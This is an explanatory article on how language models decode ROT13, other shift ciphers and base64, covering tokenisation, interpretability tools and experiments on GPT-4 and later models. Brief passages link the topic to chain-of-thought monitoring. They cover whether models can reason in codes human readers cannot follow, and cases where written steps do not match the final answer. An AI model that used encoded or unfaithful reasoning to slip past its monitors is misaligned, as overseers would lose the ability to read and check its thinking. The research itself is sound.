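# How language models decode shift ciphers, base64 and other encodings internally

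## What must a model do to decode a cipher or base64?

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, most of it from the web. Many such models can read messages in simple codes, although nobody wrote a decoding routine into them. Two common ones are ROT13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, and base64, which software uses to pack data into ordinary characters. The ability is a by-product of training, so the method lies somewhere in billions of learned numbers rather than in a readable program.

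Researchers study this question using behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In behavioural tests, they give a model coded messages and score its answers. In interpretability work, they examine the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. For both ciphers and base64, the plaintext is the original message and the ciphertext is the encoded message.

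### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places, k, forward in the alphabet. The usual name for the cipher with shift k is rot-k, short for "rotate by k". If A counts as 0 and Z as 25, encoding adds k to each letter's position and decoding takes it away again:

plaintext position = (ciphertext position − k) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the count wraps around, so one step back from A is Z. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) gives the ciphertext "FDW" with k = 3 as an example. F is 5, D is 3 and W is 22. Subtracting 3 from each leaves 2, 0 and 19, which are C, A and T. Each letter decodes independently of its neighbours. Spaces and punctuation stay in place, so the ciphertext still shows the length of each word.

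ROT13 is the case k = 13. Because 13 is half the alphabet, ROT13 is its own inverse. The letter s (18) moves to 31, which wraps around to 5, or f, and moving f another 13 places gives s again. Likewise, "stay" becomes "fgnl" and "fgnl" becomes "stay". The whole code is therefore 13 swaps (a with n, b with o, and so on). With any other shift, the decoder must move letters in the opposite direction from the encoder.

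### Base64

Base64 encodes bytes, which are groups of eight bits (zeros and ones). A plain English letter takes up one byte. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the standard procedure, which splits the 24 bits of three bytes into four groups of six and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, "+" for 62 and "/" for 63.

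Take "Man". Computers store its letters as the numbers 77, 97 and 110, which in binary are 01001101, 01100001 and 01101110. Cut every six bits, the same row of digits gives:

| Six bits | 010011 | 010110 | 000101 | 101110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 19 | 22 | 5 | 46 |
| Character | T | W | F | u |

Base64 encodes "Man" as "TWFu". T holds the first six bits of M, and W holds the last two bits of M and the first four of a, so a decoder has to combine bits from two neighbouring characters to recover any one letter. If the message ends before a group of three letters is full, the encoder fills the gap with zero bits and marks it with one or two "=" signs.

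An awkward consequence is that the same word has three different spellings in base64, depending on where it starts within the three-byte grouping. Adding spaces in front of "cat" is enough to show it:

| Plaintext | Base64 | Characters that depend on "cat" alone |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Y2F0 | Y2F0 |
| one space, then cat | IGNhdA== | Nhd |
| two spaces, then cat | ICBjYXQ= | jYX |

A third space before "cat" would complete a group and bring back Y2F0. Because a word's encoding depends on its position, YARA-X, a tool that scans files for patterns, looks for three strings for each word. For example, "ipsum" can appear as aXBzdW, lwc3Vt or pcHN1b. A model that had only learned that Y2F0 means "cat" would miss the word whenever it shifted by one character. Capitals add more variants, since "Cat" becomes Q2F0 instead of Y2F0.

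The difficulty for a model is in carrying out the decoding procedure, since neither code offers real secrecy. Base64 has no key, and Josefsson warns that it makes a password hard to recognize by sight but doesn't protect it. A shift cipher has only 25 possible keys, and in most of the tests on language models the prompt names the shift.

### Tokens and spelling

Both procedures start from individual characters, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are often several letters long. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) describes the common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. The tokeniser then applies these merges to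 new text in order of priority, which turns a frequent word into one token and leaves an unusual string in several pieces.

The model handles each token as one entry in a fixed list, which for Meta's LLaMA3-8B has 128,256 entries. It first replaces each entry with a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The entry number doesn't show that "stay" begins with s. Ciphertext adds a further difficulty because the rules for merging characters into tokens come from ordinary text. The word "stay" is a single token, but its ciphertext "fgnl" might be split into "fg" and "nl", so the token boundaries don't line up. To decode by the rule, a model has to recover the letters in each token, shift them, and combine the results into tokens it can output.

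Models do learn to spell. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. It spelled 999 correctly, and its one error was writing "beckend" for "backend". GPT-4's failures on ciphers are therefore hard to blame on ignorance of spelling.

It is less obvious how models learn which letters a token contains. Sato and Sasano used a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's internal numbers. Their probe used a token's embedding to predict whether the token contained a given letter, with the examples balanced so that guessing would score 50%. It scored 84.0% on GPT-J and 75.5% on GPT-2, two older open models. They then trained small models on text in which every letter had been swapped at random, leaving no words to learn from. The probe still scored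 58.2% when the tokeniser used byte-pair encoding, against 50.0% when each whole word was one token. So models learn some spelling from byte-pair encoding's merging procedure, which affects which fragments tend to follow which. When the same small model was trained on normal text, the probe scored 66.7%, and the difference presumably comes from the language.

An embedding that hints at a letter somewhere in a token doesn't give the token's full spelling in order. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding. In three of the four models they studied, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later ones. Yet LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of the test tokens correctly. The rest of the spelling must come from further processing, and in LLaMA3-8B the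 probes improved sharply a little under halfway through the network.

That timing may not apply to ciphers. The model in this test was about to write the next letter, so the sharp rise could partly reflect the model preparing its output. The probes also did fairly well in early layers, then worse in the middle ones. Still, the result suggests that a model must do some work to identify the letters before it can shift them.

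Models seem to reassemble letters into words readily. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when a model receives plain text one character at a time, its internal states come to represent the tokens that would normally encode that text. All the models tested did this for a substantial share of words. The text was ordinary English, so the result covers only reassembly, which a model that decodes letter by letter would need as its final step.

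### One pass through the network

The models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. The network keeps a vector at each position in the text. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, using learned weights to determine which earlier positions count. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model outputs one of the highest-scoring tokens.

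A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next-token prediction. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, typically a few dozen, whether the task is easy or hard. This limits how many steps the model can do in sequence when each step needs the result of the last. Decoding requires such a sequence, because the model must work out the spelling, then undo the shift, then assemble a word. Counting back 13 places through the alphabet one at a time would require a much longer sequence. A longer ciphertext does not automatically need more layers, because the model can apply the same operation to many letters in parallel, at different positions or within one vector.

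A chain of thought gets around the limit. It consists of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer, and every written token goes back in as input to the next pass. Prabhakar and colleagues prompted models in both ways. Their standard prompt explained the cipher, showed "fgnl" beside "stay", and asked for the answer straight away. Another prompt had the model write a numbered line for each letter, turning f into s, g into t, n into a and l into y, before it gave the word. Spelling, shifting and assembly then fall in different passes, and the result of each is on the page for the next. (Written reasoning is also something that safety researchers monitor for misbehaviour, as in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which is why they care whether a model could reason in a code that a human reader cannot follow.)

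Writing out the steps still leaves the puzzle of how the network turns one letter into another within a single pass, such as f into s on the first line. A model that answers directly also decodes a sentence over many passes, one per output token, and can use the plaintext it has already written to help with the next word.

### Three accounts of how it could work

The simplest possibility is that a model could memorize pairs of encoded and plain text, such as "fgnl" and "stay" or "TWFu" and "Man". Training text contains a good deal of ciphertext, some of it beside its plaintext. If the memorized pairs are whole words, the model should fail on shifts that are rare in web text, whatever their size. It should also fail on nonsense words, which rarely appear online in encoded form. Long messages should be no harder than short ones if their words are common, and errors should occur mostly on uncommon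 words.

These predictions are weaker if the tables store shorter chunks. A table of every three-letter chunk for one shift has 17,576 entries and would decode nonsense correctly. A table of single letters needs only 26 entries. Rare shifts would still be a problem because each shift needs its own table.

Alternatively, a model might have learned the rule, which is to shift each letter back by k. McCoy and colleagues point out that this works equally well for every k and every word, so a person who could read a ROT13 message this way could read any other shift too. A model that followed the rule exactly would be just as accurate on rare shifts as on common ones, and on nonsense as on real words, whatever the length of the message.

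Neural networks are rarely exact, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe a noisy version of the decoding algorithm in which each operation may go wrong. If the model steps through the alphabet one place at a time, errors should become more common as the shift grows. If it can step in either direction, rot-25 should be about as easy as rot-1, since one step forward undoes it, and ROT13 should be the hardest. A network that subtracted k in a single operation would show neither pattern, so a model could be using an algorithm even if its accuracy did not depend on the shift. In any noisy version, longer strings are harder to decode without a mistake. With 99% accuracy per letter and independent errors, a model gets about 93% of seven-letter words entirely right but only about 61% of fifty-letter strings.

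The remaining account starts from what language models do all day, which is to predict likely text. McCoy and colleagues put it in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate fits the code, and the second how likely it is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every candidate but the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A trained network will probably have only a blurred estimate of the fit. Several candidates then stay in play, and the most natural English among them wins. (The argument concerns the problem the model faces; McCoy and colleagues do not claim that it computes the two factors separately.)

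In one of their examples, the plaintext was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded in rot-12, and GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent but mostly wrong. Its first four words have the right lengths, the comma is in the right place, and the W and the "not" are correct, so the ciphertext did constrain the answer, but far too loosely.

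If this account is right, a model decoding a rare shift should produce readable sentences with the wrong meaning, and it should turn nonsense words into real ones. Accuracy could rise or fall with message length. More context makes each word easier to guess, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a noisy letter-by-letter procedure, but an early mistake can also cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

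These accounts can all be partly true of the same model, and some of the obvious tests don't distinguish them. A model could decode common words correctly through either memory or guessing. McCoy and colleagues note that a model has probably seen "time" in cipher more often than "emit", which has the same letters, and "time" is also the likelier guess. Nonsense strings in a familiar shift are more informative, because neither whole-word memory nor a sense of likely English can supply the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues compared words like "mariner" with strings like "xcbrouw". Decoding such strings correctly suggests that the model works on letters or short chunks. But accuracy on ROT13 alone can't show whether the model has memorised a table of 26 letters or does subtraction, because both methods give the same answers. Testing other shifts and examining the model's internal computation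 can help tell the two methods apart.

### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token ranks highest there. If the input is "fgnl" and "stay" ranks first two-thirds of the way through the layers, the plaintext is already present by then. If "stay" does not appear, the layer may still hold the word in a form that the output step cannot read. *ALICE* (2025), a study of a transformer built to solve substitution ciphers, uses the same idea, called early exit decoding, to measure how many letters are still wrong after each layer. That network only solves ciphers, so its layers are a poor guide to those of a general language model.

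Probes can pick up information that the logit lens misses, because they learn their own way of reading a layer. This flexibility is a particular problem with ciphers. A fixed shift maps each ciphertext letter to one plaintext letter, so a probe with enough examples could learn the 26-letter table and do the decoding itself. A convincing probe result needs a control, such as testing the probe on letters or shifts absent from its training data.

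A feature is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a pattern across many numbers, that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in base64 or being about cats. Researchers usually find features by training a second network to break activations down into a large set of these patterns. They then name each feature based on the passages that activate it, and these interpretations can be wrong. Attribution graphs map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

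In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector, often the direction of a feature, to the activations partway through a forward pass and watches how the output changes. This tests for cause, whereas the logit lens and probes show only that information is present. If adding a supposed "ROT13" direction made a model decode text it would otherwise have copied, the direction would very likely play some part in decoding. But a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the output, so the fair comparison is with random vectors of the same size.

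## Why is ROT13 easier for models than other shifts?

GPT-4 gave its "apocalypse" answer when decoding a message in rot-12. When McCoy and colleagues gave it the same sentence in ROT13, it got every word right. Decoding both ciphers takes the same procedure, and rot-12 shifts each letter by one fewer place. But ROT13 is over 100 times as common in web text, so a model trained on that text has seen far more examples of it.

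This explanation comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, the study that framed the question. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues argue that being trained to do this still influences a model when it is given a different task. They predict that three kinds of probability will affect the model's accuracy, though none would affect a program that simply applied the cipher's rule. Task probability is how likely a random piece of text is to illustrate the task, which they estimate for ciphers by how often each shift appears. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text, and input probability is how likely the text in the question is.

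They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor, GPT-3.5. In the cipher tests below, they asked the models to answer without writing out their working. The scores are old and are weak evidence of what the best models can do today, but the tests are still useful because they vary the three probabilities separately.

### Counting ciphers in web text

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues used C4, a large public collection of web pages, as a substitute. They searched it for phrases used to discuss shift ciphers, such as "Caesar cipher", "the next letter in the alphabet" and "rot13" (or "rot" with any other number up to 25). They checked the hits by hand and removed irrelevant ones, including mentions of a gene called ROT2 and a number-encoding scheme called rot-5. They counted each document once, however often it mentioned the cipher.

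ROT13 is by far the most common shift because people use it on forums. Rot-1, the obvious choice for explaining shift ciphers, and rot-3, which Julius Caesar used, come next. The other 22 shifts appear only occasionally. For example, ROT13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2.

These estimates are rough because they count documents that mention a cipher, whether or not they contain ciphertext, and miss ciphertext that appears without the cipher's name, such as a forum hint written in ROT13. The team also searched for ciphertext directly by looking for common words in encoded form, but accidental matches swamped the results. For example, shifting each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The estimates also assume that GPT-4's training data contained roughly the same mix of shifts as C4. A ratio of 100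 to 1 could hold despite considerable error from these sources, but smaller differences, such as the one between rot-1 and rot-3, might not.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test that needs no corpus. The test presents random strings of letters to small models from Google and Meta, with the possible shifts as candidate answers. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any consistent preference among the answers must come from the model.

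### Accuracy by shift

In their main test, McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 ordinary sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service, with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and included an example sentence with its encoded form, so the models did not have to identify the cipher. GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-3.5 scored zero on every shift except 13.

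| Shift | How common in C4 | Fewest steps to undo it | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | one of the top three | 1 | 82% | 0% |
| rot-2 | about 1/60 of ROT13 | 2 | 2% | 0% |
| rot-3 | one of the top three | 3 | 76% | 0% |
| rot-12 | under 1/100 of ROT13 | 12 | under 3% | 0% |
| ROT13 | the most common | 13 | 51% | 21% |
| rot-25 | rare | 1 | under 3% | 0% |

GPT-4's results on rot-2 are hard to explain if it had learned to count along the alphabet, because a person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. Its results on rot-25 are nearly as hard to explain that way. Frequency explains most of the pattern, and the size of the shift clearly doesn't.

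Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the more common shifts are usually also the simpler ones, so a high score on rot-1 could be due to either frequency or simplicity. ROT13 is an exception. It is the most common shift, but it also moves each letter as far as possible from its starting point, 13 places in either direction. If a model does well on ROT13 and badly on rot-12, simplicity can't explain the difference.

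The frequency account doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on ROT13, which is much more common in C4. McCoy and colleagues leave this unexplained, though they suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4. Most of the ROT13 comes from forum posts, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in articles about ciphers, so a different mix of documents would change the ratio. The table is also compatible with two other explanations. An article that explains a cipher may teach a model more than a forum post that merely uses it, or small shifts may be easier, but only after a model has had enough practice with that particular shift.

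The gap between ROT13 and rot-10 is also large when measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Whole-sentence accuracy can exaggerate a gap because a single wrong letter makes the whole answer count as wrong. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were 3.4 edits away on average for ROT13 and 68.4 for rot-10. Its ROT13 mistakes were mostly slips, as when "independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" became "impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis". Its rot-10 answers often had nothing to do with the message.

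The study found similar gaps in tasks unrelated to ciphers. "Alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. In these tests, GPT-4 had trouble sorting backwards only when the task was one people rarely write about, which makes it less likely that the cipher result is a quirk of the number 13.

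The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 to the models tested. It also compared ROT13 with ROT12 instead of ROT2, which is a fairer comparison because the two shifts are almost the same size. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded ROT13 significantly better than ROT12, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on every shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have had a more general method than GPT-4, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

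### Likely and unlikely plaintexts

Practice with the cipher is only part of the story, because GPT-4's accuracy on ROT13 itself depended heavily on the message. To test output probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and made two altered versions of their 100 sentences. In the first they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. In the second they also shuffled the words, apart from the first and last:

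- **Likely:** Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- **Less likely:** Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- **Unlikely:** Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. GPT-2 rated the three sets of sentences about equally improbable in their encoded form, so the difference in accuracy comes from the plaintext. Decoding with a 26-letter table would give the same accuracy on all three sets, and decoding with a table of memorised words would give the same accuracy on sets that differ only in word order.

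Thirteen per cent is low, but whenever GPT-4 decoded one of these sentences in full, it must have worked out each word from the ciphertext. Nobody could arrive at "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" by guessing likely English.

A second experiment examined the models' wrong answers. The team changed one word in each likely sentence to an odd one at most two edits away, then encoded the sentence in ROT13. Both models wrote the expected word more often than the one in the message. GPT-4, for example, wrote that people "changed" names for security reasons where the message had "chanted", and wrote of a bridge of their "own" where the message had "owl".

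In the first of these, GPT-4's answer contradicted only one letter of the ciphertext, since "chanted" is "punagrq" in ROT13 and "changed" is "punatrq". In another case it contradicted more, turning "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility", although the encoded word has five letters and "big" has three. But GPT-4 didn't always choose the likelier text. It correctly decoded "our mail challenge", where "main" would have been the natural guess, and then made an unrelated mistake elsewhere in the sentence.

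The models had much less practice with rare shifts, and GPT-4 sometimes answered with a famous line instead of the decoded message. Its answers to rot-10 messages included the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, the quick brown fox sentence, and a motivational saying about excellence being a habit. In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues explain this with the Bayes' rule argument from the previous section. A model with too little practice on a shift can barely tell which candidates fit the ciphertext, so it produces the likeliest text, which is often a well-known quotation. On this account, the less practice a model has had with a shift, the more it relies on which English text is likely.

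A general preference for likely text doesn't explain some errors. Asked to decode a rot-2 sentence that began "This decision was influenced by the political climate", GPT-4 answered "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute this error to the instructions, which were about ciphers and decoding and made related words more likely in the answer. How likely a word is therefore depends on the whole prompt as well as on English in general.

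### Encoding is harder than decoding

To test the effect of input probability, the team asked the models to encode plain sentences in ROT13. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the likely sentences correctly, 10% of the less likely ones and 11% of the unlikely ones. This effect is weaker than the drop from 51% to 13% in decoding, and it only just reached statistical significance. GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right in any condition.

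McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have memorised the ROT13 forms of particular words instead of learning the mapping systematically. The scores loosely fit this explanation. Accuracy halved when the words changed, then stayed level when the same words appeared in a scrambled order, as it would if GPT-4 encoded word by word and knew some words better than others. With only 100 sentences in each set, this pattern could also be due to chance.

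The gap between decoding and encoding is harder to attribute to chance. The two are the same operation in ROT13, yet on the same 100 likely sentences GPT-4 decoded 51% and encoded 21%, and GPT-3.5 decoded 21% and encoded 2%. Decoding produces ordinary English, where each word helps predict the next, whereas encoding produces strings like "rirelguvat" ("everything"), which are unlikely as text. A reliable letter table for ROT13 would work in both directions, so GPT-4 either had no such table or had one too unreliable to outweigh its tendency to produce likely text.

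### Is it only memory?

GPT-4's success with rot-1 and rot-3 could come from memorising these common ciphers or from counting a few places along the alphabet. Rot-2 and rot-25 are a better test because they also need only a step or two but are less common. GPT-4 failed on both, so whatever it had learned did not carry over to neighbouring shifts. This is strong evidence that it was not applying one general rule with the shift k as an adjustable setting, at least when it had to answer at once.

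Even with a familiar shift, models may have done more than recall whole words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o decoded "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe", without listing the letters first. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". The model got the second string right, including the wrap from c back to z, even though "zlmqwe" is not a word it could have memorised or guessed. However, it turned the first string, which is also nonsense, into an English word. One answer is weak evidence, but it shows both letter-level decoding and a bias towards likely text.

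*Embers* compares tasks of roughly equal difficulty but different frequency, and attributes the difference in accuracy to frequency. But ROT13 also has an advantage unrelated to how much practice a model has had, because shifting a letter in either direction gives the same result. With any other shift, a model can move the letters in the wrong direction, as Prabhakar and colleagues saw GPT-4 do when it wrote out its steps. With ROT13, every example of encoding is also an example of decoding, which doubles the useful practice. Direction can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 did even better on rot-1 and rot-3, where it could have gone the wrong way, but it could account for some of the gap between ROT13 and rot-12.

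Accuracy also doesn't show which mechanism a model uses. A circuit that does arithmetic might work only for the value of k the model had practised, and it would then score the same as a memorised table. McCoy and colleagues argue that rare shifts are harder for these models than common ones, but they say explicitly that they aren't claiming the models can't do them. Better prompts might bring out an ability that the direct question didn't.

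### Later models

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that rare ciphers have become much less of an obstacle, though most of the models tested are already old. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* used a shift of 12, on which GPT-4 had scored under 3%. On natural text, GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy was 36%, 11% and zero in the three conditions, while Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, scored zero in all three. GPT-4o was free to write out its working and sometimes did, so the 36% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's score.

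*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes a parallel case outside the shift ciphers, Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is about as simple as a Caesar cipher but less common in training text. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better than the larger GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash. Token boundaries are unlikely to be why Atbash is harder, since encoding multiplied the number of tokens by 2.44 for Atbash and 2.48 for Caesar. The paper's interpretation is that reasoning models transfer better to unfamiliar letter swaps. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model in the same sense, beat o4-mini, so written reasoning can't be the only thing that helps.

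Better instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for generating task instructions on several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the new instructions helped most on the less common shifts. They may have helped by explaining what to do when a shift goes past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models already had most of the abilities they needed for rare shifts, and part of their difficulty was in carrying out the procedure. The gains were uneven, however. On rot-10, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably and GPT-4o got worse.

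ROT13 is no longer much of a test for chatbots. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several of them one ROT13 message without naming the cipher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all decoded it. Safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stopped the chat, apparently because the message looked like an attempt to disguise a request. Sweigart concluded that even fast models without deep thinking can read ROT13, but all three successful models displayed some reasoning before answering. The DeepSeek model reasoned for 21 seconds, working through the message letter by letter. Sweigart mentions no use of tools and did not test a rare shift.

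The closest comparison of common and rare codes in recent frontier models tests reasoning in a code rather than decoding it. *All Code, No Thought* had up to ten models solve maths problems while writing their reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. The frontier models reasoned accurately in ROT13, but even they struggled in lesser-known ciphers, and performance tracked how common each cipher was in training data. Models could often translate a cipher into English accurately but still reason badly in it. So frequency still matters a great deal for working in a code, which requires writing ciphertext as well as reading it. GPT-4 was also worse at encoding than decoding.

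For decoding, the gap has clearly narrowed in models that can write out their steps. It is not yet known whether it has closed for a current leading model that must answer at once, without reasoning or tools. A fair test would repeat the 2023 design on such a model, comparing ROT13 with rot-12 on both likely and unlikely sentences.

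## What does writing out the steps change?

When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it failed on nearly every rare shift. When Prabhakar and colleagues had it write a line for each letter first, its average accuracy across the 25 shifts rose to 32%. Following those steps without error would give 100%, and most of their study tries to explain why GPT-4 improved a lot but still fell short of that.

### Four ways of asking

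The experiments used GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All three showed similar trends, but the closer analysis covers only GPT-4. Llama's baseline is hard to interpret because its training included worked reasoning and it wrote out steps even when the prompt didn't ask for them.

To hold tokenisation steady, the team used seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into exactly two tokens, the first of three letters and the second of four. This controls only the plaintext, since a word may split differently once enciphered. They scored each word by the probability GPT-2 assigned it after the phrase "The word is", and picked words at five evenly spaced levels of probability. The top level had ordinary words such as "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom level had strings such as "jsxrouw" and "levjspx". With 100 words per level and 25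 shifts, there were 12,500 items to decode.

Besides the standard and letter-by-letter prompts, the team tried one that listed every letter's position in the alphabet and had GPT-4 write out the subtraction, in lines such as f → (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18 → s. The last prompt used only numbers. GPT-4 had to shift each number in a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 back by 13, which gives 18, 19, 0, 24.

Writing the steps as arithmetic worked better than writing them as letters. When the task used only numbers, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift, and most of its few errors were in replies cut off by the length limit.

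So GPT-4 could subtract k and wrap around the end of the alphabet, and Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it had the core abilities for the task. But the number version removes several difficulties at once. GPT-4 didn't have to find the letters inside a token or know the alphabet by position, and the correct answer wasn't a word, so GPT-4 couldn't replace it with a likelier one. The prompt with written arithmetic helps narrow down which difficulties matter. It supplied the alphabet and the formula, yet GPT-4 still did better at 13 than at neighbouring shifts, so it wasn't simply carrying out the written sums.

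### Accuracy by shift and by word

When GPT-4 wrote out the letters, its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered as the shift approached 25. It decoded likely words much more accurately than nonsense throughout. Prabhakar and colleagues read the fall and recovery as a sign of noisy step-by-step decoding, and the jump at 13 as a sign of memorization. They took the gap between likely words and nonsense as a sign that GPT-4 was biased towards probable text.

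They checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor moves the odds of a correct answer while the others stay fixed. If p is the chance that GPT-4 decodes an item correctly, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (log probability of the ciphertext) + b₂ × (log probability of the plaintext) + b₃ × (shift frequency) + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k)

The term min(k, 26 − k) is the shorter distance around the alphabet to the plaintext letter, which is 6 for rot-20. The term k is the distance for a model that only counts backwards. Plaintext probability tests whether the model favors likely words, and shift frequency, taken from the web counts in *Embers*, tests whether it relies on memory. The ciphertext's probability is a control.

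Every factor except the ciphertext's probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With thousands of trials, even a small effect can produce a tiny p-value, so these results show that the effects exist but not that they are large. The frequency term also depends heavily on a single shift, ROT13.

When GPT-4 answered at once, it failed on rot-2 as badly as on rot-12. When it wrote out the steps, it did better on short distances than on long ones, even for shifts such as rot-25 that are rare on the web. Each written line handles one letter, so the process that becomes less reliable with distance must happen inside the network while it produces that line. That process could be counting along the alphabet, or it could be looser associations between letters, stronger for near neighbours such as x and y than for distant pairs.

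GPT-4's wrong letters support the idea that it could shift letters in both directions. In rot-20, the plaintext letter s becomes m. A decoder can recover s by going back 20 places from m or forward 6. GPT-4 sometimes went back 6 instead and wrote g, as if the shift were 6. Prabhakar and colleagues plotted the shift implied by each letter GPT-4 wrote for rot-20 to rot-23. Each plot had one peak at the correct shift, k, and another at 26 − k. In the errors at 26 − k, GPT-4 seems to have moved the shorter distance but in the wrong direction.

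### When the steps and the answer disagree

GPT-4 often gave a final answer that its own lines didn't spell. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a chain that reads S, T, A, Z followed by the answer "STAY". If the Z was a slip, the change rescues the answer, but if the message really was "STAZ", the change ruins it. They counted both outcomes for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words at two shifts:

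| Steps and answer | rot-4, likely | rot-4, unlikely | ROT13, likely | ROT13, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, answer right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

For 84 of 100 likely words in ROT13, GPT-4 made mistakes in the written steps, but it still gave the right answer for 55 of those 84. Someone who read only the steps would have mispredicted GPT-4's final answer for at least 56 of the 100 words. For unlikely words in ROT4, GPT-4 wrote correct steps 21 times but gave a wrong answer after 14 of them.

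The accuracy of GPT-4's written steps barely depended on how likely the word was. At ROT13, it got 16 chains right for likely words and 16 for unlikely ones, and at rot-4 it got 26 and 21. But its final answers were right for 70 likely words and 26 unlikely ones at ROT13, and for 53 and 8 at rot-4. The preference for probable text therefore mostly affected the last line, where GPT-4 put the letters together. ROT13's advantage over rot-4 appeared only in the final answers. Its chains were no better than those for rot-4, as the distance effect would predict.

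In the table, the final answers were less accurate than the steps only for unlikely words at rot-4. In the other three columns the answers were more accurate, by a wide margin for likely words. This does not fit well with Prabhakar and colleagues' statement that the answers were generally less accurate than the steps.

Models often reach the right answer after faulty steps in tasks other than ciphers, too. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

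### Is there a second route to the answer?

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two ways to reach a ROT13 answer. It could join the letters it had just written out, or decode the ciphertext directly using what it had memorised in training. If it used both, the direct route could correct errors in the written steps. For rot-4, a rare shift, GPT-4 would have only the written steps, and it did recover from faulty steps in fewer cases than for ROT13 (34 against 55 for likely words).

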